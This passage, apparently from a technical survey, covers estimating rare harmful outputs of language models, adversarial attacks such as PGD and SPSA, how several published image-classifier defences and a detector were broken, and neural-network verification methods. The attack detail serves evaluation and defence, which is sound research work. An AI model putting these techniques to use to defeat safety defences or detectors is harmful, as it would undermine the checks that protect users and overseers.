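Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and extends the line to rarer queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has been multiplied by two thirds, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it is multiplied by two thirds again with each further tenfold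 increase in the number of queries, giving 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all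 the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

Small risks add up across queries, so the worst query is not the only concern. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

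The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt and users find new applications. It also assumes that the line stays straight, which Jones and colleagues checked over at most three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion in deployment has to extend the line over six.

Other researchers try to measure a small probability directly for one fixed prompt. A common approach is importance sampling, which samples from an altered model that produces the rare behaviour more often and then corrects for the alteration. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction, which weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An output that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely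 counts as a thousandth of an output. Researchers have also used importance sampling to find rare failures of reinforcement learning agents.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and spends more of the computation on beginnings that look as if they might lead to toxic stories. Suppose the program has started 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn toxic. It replaces those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50 stories, each with a weight of 0.0196, so the total weight of each group is unchanged. The program then continues all 100 stories, regroups them at intervals, and estimates the probability of a toxic story by adding up the weights of those that became toxic. Liu and colleagues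 prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability, however badly the program judges which beginnings might turn toxic.

The method was tested on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples, too few for ordinary sampling to find a single toxic story in most runs. Averaged over 40 runs, three selected versions of the method came within 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of the reference value. Two competing methods that sample from an altered distribution missed it by 10.5 and 34.7 per cent.

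The experiment was less precise than these percentages suggest. The reference value came from 1,048,576 ordinary samples, of which only about 13 were toxic stories, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. The spread between individual runs was also larger than the estimate, so a developer who ran the method once could be far off. The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, while a version that grouped the stories only by how toxic they already looked needed more than twice as many.

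On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were between 14 and 26 per cent for harmful answers that occurred between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent of the time, which is often enough to count by ordinary sampling. In all these experiments another model scored the outputs, so the estimates are only as accurate as its scores.

The probability of rarer events is hard to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, known from an earlier study that ran about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the network's internal values tended to overestimate, especially for the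 rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it assumed a distribution for the internal values that sometimes fitted poorly.

The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When the penalty was heavy, the method that tended to overestimate did best. That preference seems right for a safety decision, because a mistaken estimate of zero looks the same as a correct one.

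### When a probabilistic bound is sound

An estimate can be close to the truth on average without being a bound. A bound computed from random samples cannot be sound in the strict sense used for verifiers, because an unlucky sample is always possible, but a method for computing such bounds can be sound in a probabilistic sense. It is sound at 95 per cent confidence if, whatever the true failure rate, its bounds are wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. This must hold for the number of tests actually run, not just approximately for very large numbers of tests.

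Some standard formulas give misleading limits on the failure rate when no test fails. One textbook method takes the observed failure rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is also zero, even after only ten tests.

Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson limits, a 1934 method based on the exact probability of each possible number of failures. After N clean tests the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/N), where α is the permitted chance of error. At 95 per cent confidence this is about 3.7/N, which is higher than 3/N because the method divides the 5 per cent chance of error between a lower limit and an upper one. Someone who needs only an upper limit can use the whole 5 per cent, which gives 3/N again. Both limits are sound if the tests are independent and the judge is right.

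The extrapolation by Jones and colleagues has no such guarantee, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, because nothing limits how far the true values may depart from the fitted line. An unbiased estimate does guarantee a lower limit on p. The estimate is never negative and averages p, so it can exceed 20p in at most one run in twenty. Dividing the result of a run by 20 therefore gives a lower limit at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate guarantees no upper limit, because an unbiased method can return zero in nearly every run.

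For language models, one can prove a lower limit on the probability of harm that holds with certainty, not just with high statistical confidence. The model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these. The exact probability of any harmful reply can therefore be calculated once it is found, and the total probability of harm must be at least that large. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies, guided by internal signals that tend to accompany harmful text, and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches. Misleading signals don't affect the proof, because the signals only determine where the program searches.

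In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and the model's ordinary randomness setting, sampling found no harmful reply and gave limits of 0 and 5.2 per cent on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. A harmful reply was therefore possible, with a probability between one in 2.4 million and one in 19. Proving a much lower upper limit in the same way would require finding harmless replies that together account for almost all of the probability. The experiment also covered only one prompt and used a list of three chemical names to decide whether a reply was harmful.

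## What a search that finds no failure supports

Adversarial testing replaces random sampling with a deliberate search for counterexamples. It turns the specification into a score v(x), which is positive when the output for x lacks the property P and zero or negative when the output has it. The tester then looks for

the maximum of v(x) over all x in S.

Any x with a positive score is a counterexample. If the maximum score is zero or less, the specification holds. But a search returns only the highest score it has found, and except in small problems, the tester cannot tell whether a higher one exists.

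For an image classifier, v(x) can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the network gives the right label, "sloth", a score of 9.1 and the highest-scoring wrong label, "race car", a score of 4.0, then v is −5.1. The tester has to find a small change to the pixels that raises v above zero.

### Following the gradient

Trying changes at random is slow, because most of them hardly affect v. Calculus offers a shortcut. The gradient of v lists, for each pixel value, how fast v rises as that value increases, and a computer can calculate the whole list for a few times the cost of running the network once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack on image classifiers, uses it as follows:

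1. Pick a random image x₀ within the allowed distance ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient of v at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If a value has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times or more, and stop if v becomes positive.

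In symbols, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇v(xₖ))),

where ∇v is the gradient and Π is the projection. (The method climbs, but its name says "descent" because programmers often minimise −v instead.) Suppose a pixel value is 100, ε is eight brightness levels and α is two. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection turns into 108. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a more general formula for other ways of measuring distance, which replaces the sign with whichever direction is steepest under the chosen measure.

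The gradient describes only the area immediately around the current image, so PGD can get stuck on a low peak when there is a higher one elsewhere in S. Testers therefore restart it from other random images and count the original image as broken if any run succeeds. A thousand restarts of a hundred steps each take 100,000 gradient calculations, which is a lot for one photograph but very few compared with its 10²¹⁴⁷ neighbours.

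Restarts can matter more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 57.4 per cent of attacked images correctly. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered that only to 57.2 per cent, but an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, lowered it to 52.9 per cent with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. He used a subset of 1,000 test images, so sampling error may explain part of the drop. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four data sets, but the comparison between the two kinds of model came out the same, so a search that is too weak to measure robustness may still be good enough to compare similar models.

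In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed security against any "first-order adversary", an attacker who relies on gradients, as a natural and broad guarantee. This guarantee means little for a model whose gradients are misleading, and many defences published soon afterwards turned out to have misleading gradients.

### A lower bound where assurance needs an upper one

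A search that finds n counterexamples proves that at least n exist. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that an engineer who wants a security guarantee instead needs a reason to believe that at most n exist. More searching can raise the lower bound, but it gives an upper bound only if it covers all of S.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD finds a mislabelled variant for 300 of those. The classifier's empirical robust accuracy is 60 per cent. Its true worst-case accuracy on these images is at most 60 per cent and could be zero. The 3/N bound doesn't apply, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random.

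Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = true worst-case error − error under that attack.

Obscurity is never negative, so a weak search always errs towards making the model look safer. Ordinary test error, by contrast, is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low. A search that finds few counterexamples gives the same score whether few exist or they are hard for that search to find.

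The obscurity usually can't be calculated, because the true error is unknown. The typing-error experiment by Huang and colleagues is an exception, because they could try every variant. The obscurity of their attack-trained network to HotFlip was 49 percentage points.

The problem gets worse when developers use the attack's score to choose between designs. A design can score better because it has fewer counterexamples or because its counterexamples are harder for that particular attack to find, and the second is often easier to achieve.

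### Defences that collapsed

In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot hoped that standard tools would settle which defences worked. They had helped to create CleverHans, a library of reference attacks, and wrote that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This is hard to reconcile with the argument about lower bounds in the same essay. A shared library prevents the common problem of researchers testing a defence with their own badly written version of an attack, but it can't show that a different attack would fail.

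Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed this the next year. They repeated the evaluations of five published defences, then attacked each one with a method that suited it. Two of the defences had taken top places in a competition where attackers could not see the model. The table gives the share of images that each defended classifier labelled correctly. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to two brightness levels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and by up to eight on CIFAR-10.

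| Defence | Images | Attack like the original one | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classifying | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% |
| A network that removes noise | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which makes images more like the training data | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% |
| Training on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

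Plain PGD defeated the noise-removing network. Its designers had tested it on images altered to fool the undefended classifier, and the defence removed those alterations. Uesato and colleagues treated the noise remover and the classifier as one network and followed the gradient through both.

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. Against this defence and PixelDefend, they used SPSA, which requires only running the model. It picks a random pattern of small increases and decreases across all the pixels, scores the image with the pattern added and again with it subtracted, and uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many patterns gives a rough gradient.

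They also tested a detector that flagged images unlike the training data. It caught 99.7 per cent of ordinary PGD attacks while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of clean images. When the search looked for images that were both mislabelled and typical of the training data, the detector caught none of them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist an attacker who knew the weights, and none came with a proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0 and 9 per cent, and partly broke the other, which kept 55 per cent.

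The attacks were fairly simple. Many defences, such as JPEG compression, process an image but leave it looking nearly the same. The attacker can run this processing normally but calculate the gradient as if it had changed nothing. The gradient is then slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but good enough over many steps. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

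Three of the seven defences were also in the DeepMind study. The two groups used different attacks, and both cut the accuracy of all three to 10 per cent or less, so a mistake by either group is unlikely to explain the drops. The DeepMind researchers had picked defences they suspected, so their count is weak evidence about defences in general. The count of seven out of nine is better evidence because it covers every defence of its kind at one conference.

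Researchers then began to design attacks around each defence, called adaptive attacks, but these still missed failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the language model defences they tested.

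Training on attacked images held up in both 2018 studies. SPSA was a slightly weaker attack than PGD here, leaving the model with 51 per cent accuracy instead of 47. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive". It is still much better evidence than a single failed attack, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A model whose counterexamples are hard to find using gradients would probably have done worse against SPSA.

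### Checking the search

A null result is more informative if the tester can show that the search would probably have found a failure. Some checks cost very little. Athalye and colleagues list signs that a gradient search is not working:

- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes. It should always succeed then, since it could replace the sloth with a photograph of a race car.
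- A much larger ε does not make the attack succeed much more often.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker who cannot see the gradients does better than one who can.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds counterexamples that the gradient search missed.

A search can pass all these checks and still be weak. A more direct test is to plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the network. For each test image they draw some variants well inside the allowed distance and others exactly at its edge. They then train a new last layer to put the original and the inner variants in one class and the edge variants in another. If it separates them perfectly, every edge variant is a counterexample for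 the modified network. They run the original attack on that network and record how often it finds a counterexample, which need not be one of those they planted. An attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95 per cent of the images. (SoundnessBench later applied the idea of planted counterexamples to verifiers.)

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak, and it detected the weakness in eleven. Two of those eleven defences had never been broken before. For one of them, the original attack found a counterexample in only 4 per cent of the modified networks, although every network contained at least one. The cause was a programming error that let part of the model change during the attack. Once they had fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the real defence's accuracy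 fell from the published 60.15 per cent to at most 1 per cent. The other defence was a detector with a reported accuracy of 99 per cent. The original attack had ignored the detector, and an attack that took it into account reduced the accuracy to less than 12 per cent.

The two evaluations that wrongly passed show what planted faults can miss. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the model's label instead of the true label, so it corrected the model's mistakes on some images. The planted faults did not reveal this error because the modified networks make no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, the planted faults were so easy to find that random sampling found them more than 75 per cent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend running a random search alongside the attack and doubting any attack that does not clearly beat it.

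Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an attack that finds no counterexamples, because real counterexamples may be harder to find than planted ones. An attack that finds 95 per cent of the planted ones may find a much smaller share of the real ones. Failing the test does not invalidate the counterexamples an attack does find. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences failed it, but their counterexamples were still genuine.

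A null result is harder to attribute to a weak search when the tester uses adaptive attacks, several dissimilar methods and planted faults. When combining methods, the tester should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each break 30 per cent of the images, together they may break between 30 and 60 per cent, so reporting only one attack's result could omit up to half the known failures. None of these practices gives an upper bound on the failures that remain. They give a reason to think the search was good, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the faults the search can find resemble the faults that matter.

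### Rare failures in driving and balancing

These weaknesses all concern searches that find no failure. A successful search finds a real fault, often with little computation, and the developer can examine it and perhaps train the model on it. Searching requires only a way to run the system and recognise a failure, so it can test models too large for current verifiers, or systems with parts that are hard to describe mathematically, such as a simulated road.

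The clearest evidence of the savings comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which tested agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it controls a humanoid body with 21 joint movements and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The tester chooses the starting condition (the shape of the track or the initial pose) but not the chance events that follow. All starting conditions come from the range the agent would ordinarily meet, so no attacker is involved.

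The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000. A tester who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall would need to run more random episodes than the agent needed to learn the task. She would also see too few falls to train a program to recognise dangerous poses.

Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell much more often. The training records included the starting conditions of those falls. They trained a small network f to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. The predicted probabilities need not be accurate as long as f ranks the starting conditions correctly by risk. It can do this even if the finished agent is a thousand times safer than the earlier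 one, provided both have trouble with the same poses.

To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the median over five agents for each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes per failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
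| Time per failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time per failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Random testing needed a median of 198 times as many episodes as the search for driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. On a real car, the reduction in episodes would matter more, because each episode needs a road and a safety driver.

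A simpler search reran the poses that had caused falls during training. It usually beat random testing, but for one of the five humanoid agents it found no falls. That agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others, so a tester who relied on this search alone would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

### From finding a failure to estimating the risk

A tester cannot work out from one failure how often the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, which others later used for language models. The program draws starting conditions at random and keeps each one with probability √f(x), so it keeps risky conditions more often. It corrects for this by counting each failure as Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these corrected counts divided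 by the number of episodes.

The square root comes from minimising the estimate's variance. If r(x) is how often a condition x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the program tests it, the variance depends on the sum of r(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all conditions. This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to r(x)√f(x).

Suppose 99 per cent of tracks are easy, with a predicted failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1 per cent are hard, with a predicted rate of 1 in 4. The program keeps one in a hundred of the easy tracks and half of the hard ones. Z is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149. Hard tracks then make up about a third of the tests. A crash on a hard track counts as about 0.03 of a crash, and a crash on an easy one counts as 1.49 crashes.

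The estimate remains unbiased even if these predictions are wrong, provided that f is never zero for a condition in which the agent can fail. But bad predictions make the estimate vary more from run to run, which can be dangerous. Suppose one track in a thousand always causes a crash, and the predictor wrongly rates all such tracks as easy. They would make up about one test in 1,500, compared with one in 1,000 under random testing. Most runs of 500 tests would miss them and underestimate the risk, while a few would overestimate it enough to keep the average right.

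In the experiments, the predictions were good enough for guided testing to estimate the failure rate in fewer episodes than random testing. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, guided testing took 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These reductions, roughly 14-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding one failure. This makes sense, because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

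The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the tester would have had no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would not have worked, because reliability rose and fell during training.

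The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble the earlier failures. If training removed every old weakness and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct the tests to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing and provides a fallback if random testing finds several failures. It does not protect against a failure that is both new and too rare for random testing to find.

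### Simple mazes

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues found mazes that defeated otherwise capable agents by optimising the layout to make the agent fail. According to Kohli and colleagues, the agents still failed often after the researchers simplified the mazes by removing many of the walls.

The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. Ruderman and colleagues had set out to ask whether biases in the usual distribution of training mazes leave agents unprepared for some layouts. The transfer fits that explanation but does not prove it, since a flaw in one network's weights would be less likely to affect a differently built network. The transfer also makes each counterexample more useful, because a developer who replaces a faulty agent with a new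 design can test the new one on the old mazes. If it fails there too, she has found a fault without another search.

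## Proving a property by bounding every output

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers ran PGD on an image of an eight for 200 steps with ten random restarts, allowing it to change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the result as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

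To prove that no such change exists, a verifier works with the whole input set S at once. The network's outputs from S usually form a complicated shape. The verifier encloses that shape in a simpler one, such as a box, and checks whether the box contains an output that violates the specification. If it contains none, the specification holds. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the violating output from S.

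Researchers have used this idea to analyze ordinary software since the late 1970s, under the name abstract interpretation. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a tool based on it that checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. Astrée raises very few false alarms, which are warnings about correct programs. Analysis with simple boxes raises many more on neural networks, and the methods in this section differ mainly in how they get rid of them.

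A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5.

The specification requires y to be at least 0.25 for every allowed input, which is easy to confirm by hand. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which runs from −2 to 2. The two neurons are A = ReLU(s) and B = ReLU(s − 1), and the output is y = A − B + 0.5. When s is below 0, both neurons return 0 and y is 0.5. As s goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and it stays at 1.5 for larger s. So y never falls below 0.5. A verifier can't work through the cases this way for a network with thousands of neurons, so it has to reach the conclusion from bounds on the separate neurons.

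### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the rules are

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. For the radius, the worst case is that every input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum the same way, so only the size of each weight matters. ReLU never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both limits.

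In the small network this takes four steps:

1. Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1.
2. Before its ReLU, A has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2. B has centre −1 and radius 2, so it lies between −3 and 1.
3. After the ReLUs, A lies between 0 and 2 (centre 1, radius 1) and B between 0 and 1 (centre 0.5, radius 0.5).
4. The output has centre 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it lies between −0.5 and 2.5.

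IBP fails to prove the specification because the lower limit of −0.5 is below 0.25. The intervals for A and B were exact, but combining them introduced an error. The lower limit comes from A = 0 and B = 1, which can't occur together because B equals 1 only when s is 2, and A is then 2. IBP tracks the range of each neuron but not their shared dependence on s. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from a box that contains impossible combinations, so the error tends to grow.

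Bounding each output separately introduces an error that is easy to remove. Suppose an image classifier computes its score for "sloth" as h + 1 and its score for "race car" as h, where h is a neuron with a value between 0 and 5. "Sloth" always wins by exactly 1. But separate bounds put the "sloth" score between 1 and 6 and the "race car" score between 0 and 5, which would allow "race car" to win by 4. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by merging the network's last layer with the specification, which subtracts the scores before the bounds are calculated.

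Gowal and colleagues concede that IBP's bounds can be quite weak for networks in general. They use it mainly because it is fast enough to run at every training step, which lets the network adapt to it.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU receives a value t between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and returns z. The smallest convex shape around its bent graph is a triangle with three sides:

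z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the straight line from the left end of the graph to the right end, with slope u/(u − l). *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same triangle. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, so the verifier can treat it exactly, without the triangle.

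A lower limit on y requires a lower limit on A and an upper limit on B. B receives a value between −3 and 1, so its upper line has slope 1/4 and gives B ≤ (s + 2)/4. For A, any line αs with a slope α from 0 to 1 stays on or below the ReLU's graph. With α = 1/4,

y ≥ s/4 − (s + 2)/4 + 0.5 = 0.

The terms in s cancel, so the limit holds for every input. It is better than −0.5 but still below 0.25, so the proof fails again.

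The limit depends heavily on the slope. For a general α, the same calculation gives y ≥ (α − 1/4)s, whose lowest value is −2|α − 1/4|. A slope of 0 gives −0.5, no better than IBP, and a slope of 1 gives −1.5, which is worse. Verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, refers to this adjustment. But no slope can raise the limit above 0, because at s = 0 the two triangles allow A = 0 and B = 1/2, which gives y = 0. The real network gives A = 0 and B = 0 there.

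In a network with more layers, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier. The verifier repeats this until only the inputs remain. The lowest value of a weighted sum over a box is easy to calculate. To draw the lines, the verifier needs l and u for every neuron, which it gets from IBP or by running the same backward calculation for each neuron in turn.

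### Putting a price on inconsistency

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same problem as adversarial testing, finding the largest violation of the specification over S. In the small network the violation is 0.25 − y, or B − A − 0.25, and its true maximum is −0.25.

Finding that maximum is hard in a large network because the layers have to agree with each other. Here, the value p that enters A must equal s, and the value q that enters B must equal s − 1. Dvijotham and colleagues drop these requirements and charge for breaking them. They maximise

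ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) − 0.25 + μ₁(p − s) + μ₂(q − s + 1),

where p, q and s may each take any value in their own ranges, and μ₁ and μ₂ are fixed numbers called multipliers. In a real run of the network, both brackets are zero and the extra terms vanish. Every real run is thus among the choices, with its true violation, so the maximum cannot be lower than the true one. This holds for any multipliers at all. The problem has also become easy, because p, q and s no longer interact and each can be chosen separately.

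With μ₁ = 1/4 and μ₂ = −1/4, the terms in s cancel. ReLU(q) − q/4 is at most 3/4, −ReLU(p) + p/4 is at most 0, and the constants add up to −1/2. The violation is therefore at most 1/4, so y is at least 0. Other multipliers give other limits:

| μ₁ | μ₂ | Violation is at most | y is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1/8 | −1/8 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1/4 | −1/4 | 0.25 | 0 |

The method gives the IBP limit when it doesn't penalize inconsistency, and the limit from the triangles when it uses the best multipliers. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks their best bound always equals the bound from Ehlers's 2017 linear program, which uses the triangles.

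Searching for good multipliers is more practical than solving the linear program directly. Finding the best ones is a convex problem, so following the slope downhill leads to the best answer, not just a local one. The verifier can also stop at any time and still have a valid bound, as in the middle row of the table. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) builds on this idea by having a second neural network propose the multipliers. Bad multipliers make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

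The formulation also covers activation functions other than ReLU, and input sets such as "at most ten pixels change". Kohli and colleagues propose this method, which is sound but incomplete. In the small network, it is sound because its lower limit is never above the true minimum of 0.5. It is incomplete because its best lower limit is 0, however long it runs, so there is a true specification it can never prove.

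### The limit of treating neurons separately

Many verifiers solve the linear program only approximately, so more computation might help. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the existing verifiers based on linear relaxation, including the dual ones, fit into a single framework. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to calculate the best bound that the framework allows. They tested both ordinary and robustly trained networks, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST and images from CIFAR.

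A network's true robustness lies between what a verifier can prove and what an attack fails to break. Salman and colleagues found that the exact solution did not significantly narrow the gap between existing verifiers and PGD, and concluded that the whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier. Their conclusion rests on experiments with particular networks, so the barrier may be lower for others, such as those trained to suit the verifier.

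The small network shows that the barrier comes from approximating each ReLU separately. Each ReLU already has the tightest convex shape that fits it alone, but the verifier doesn't use the fact that A ≥ B always holds. Adding this constraint would raise the limit on y from 0 to 0.5.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by treating its output as a function of all its inputs, not just of their weighted sum. This gets past the barrier as Salman and colleagues defined it, but it would not help with the small network. B is 0 when both inputs are −1 and 1 when both are 1, so any convex shape that contains these two cases also allows B = 1/2 halfway between them, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. A can still be 0 there, which again gives y = 0.

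Other relaxations do link neurons. Semidefinite programming (SDP) tracks the products of pairs of neurons, which usually gives much tighter bounds but requires a great deal of computation for large networks. Maleki and colleagues propose a compromise that tracks only selected products and uses second-order cone programming, which takes less computation. With the same basic constraints, its bound is at least as tight as the linear bound but no tighter than the SDP bound.

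To prove that an image of an eight keeps its label, a verifier has to rule out the nine other digits, some of which are much easier to rule out than others. One procedure first tries the relaxation that needs the least computation on each digit, and moves to a more demanding one only if that fails. On a small MNIST network, it certified as many images as a semidefinite programming (SDP) verifier, in up to 86 per cent less time.

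### Splitting into cases

One can also get past the barrier by splitting the problem. Consider the small network separately for s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0:

- If s ≤ 0, A is off and equals 0. The value that enters B is at most −1, so B is off too, and y = 0.5.
- If s ≥ 0, A is on and equals s. The value that enters B now lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is B ≤ s/2. Then y ≥ s − s/2 + 0.5 = 0.5 + s/2, which is at least 0.5.

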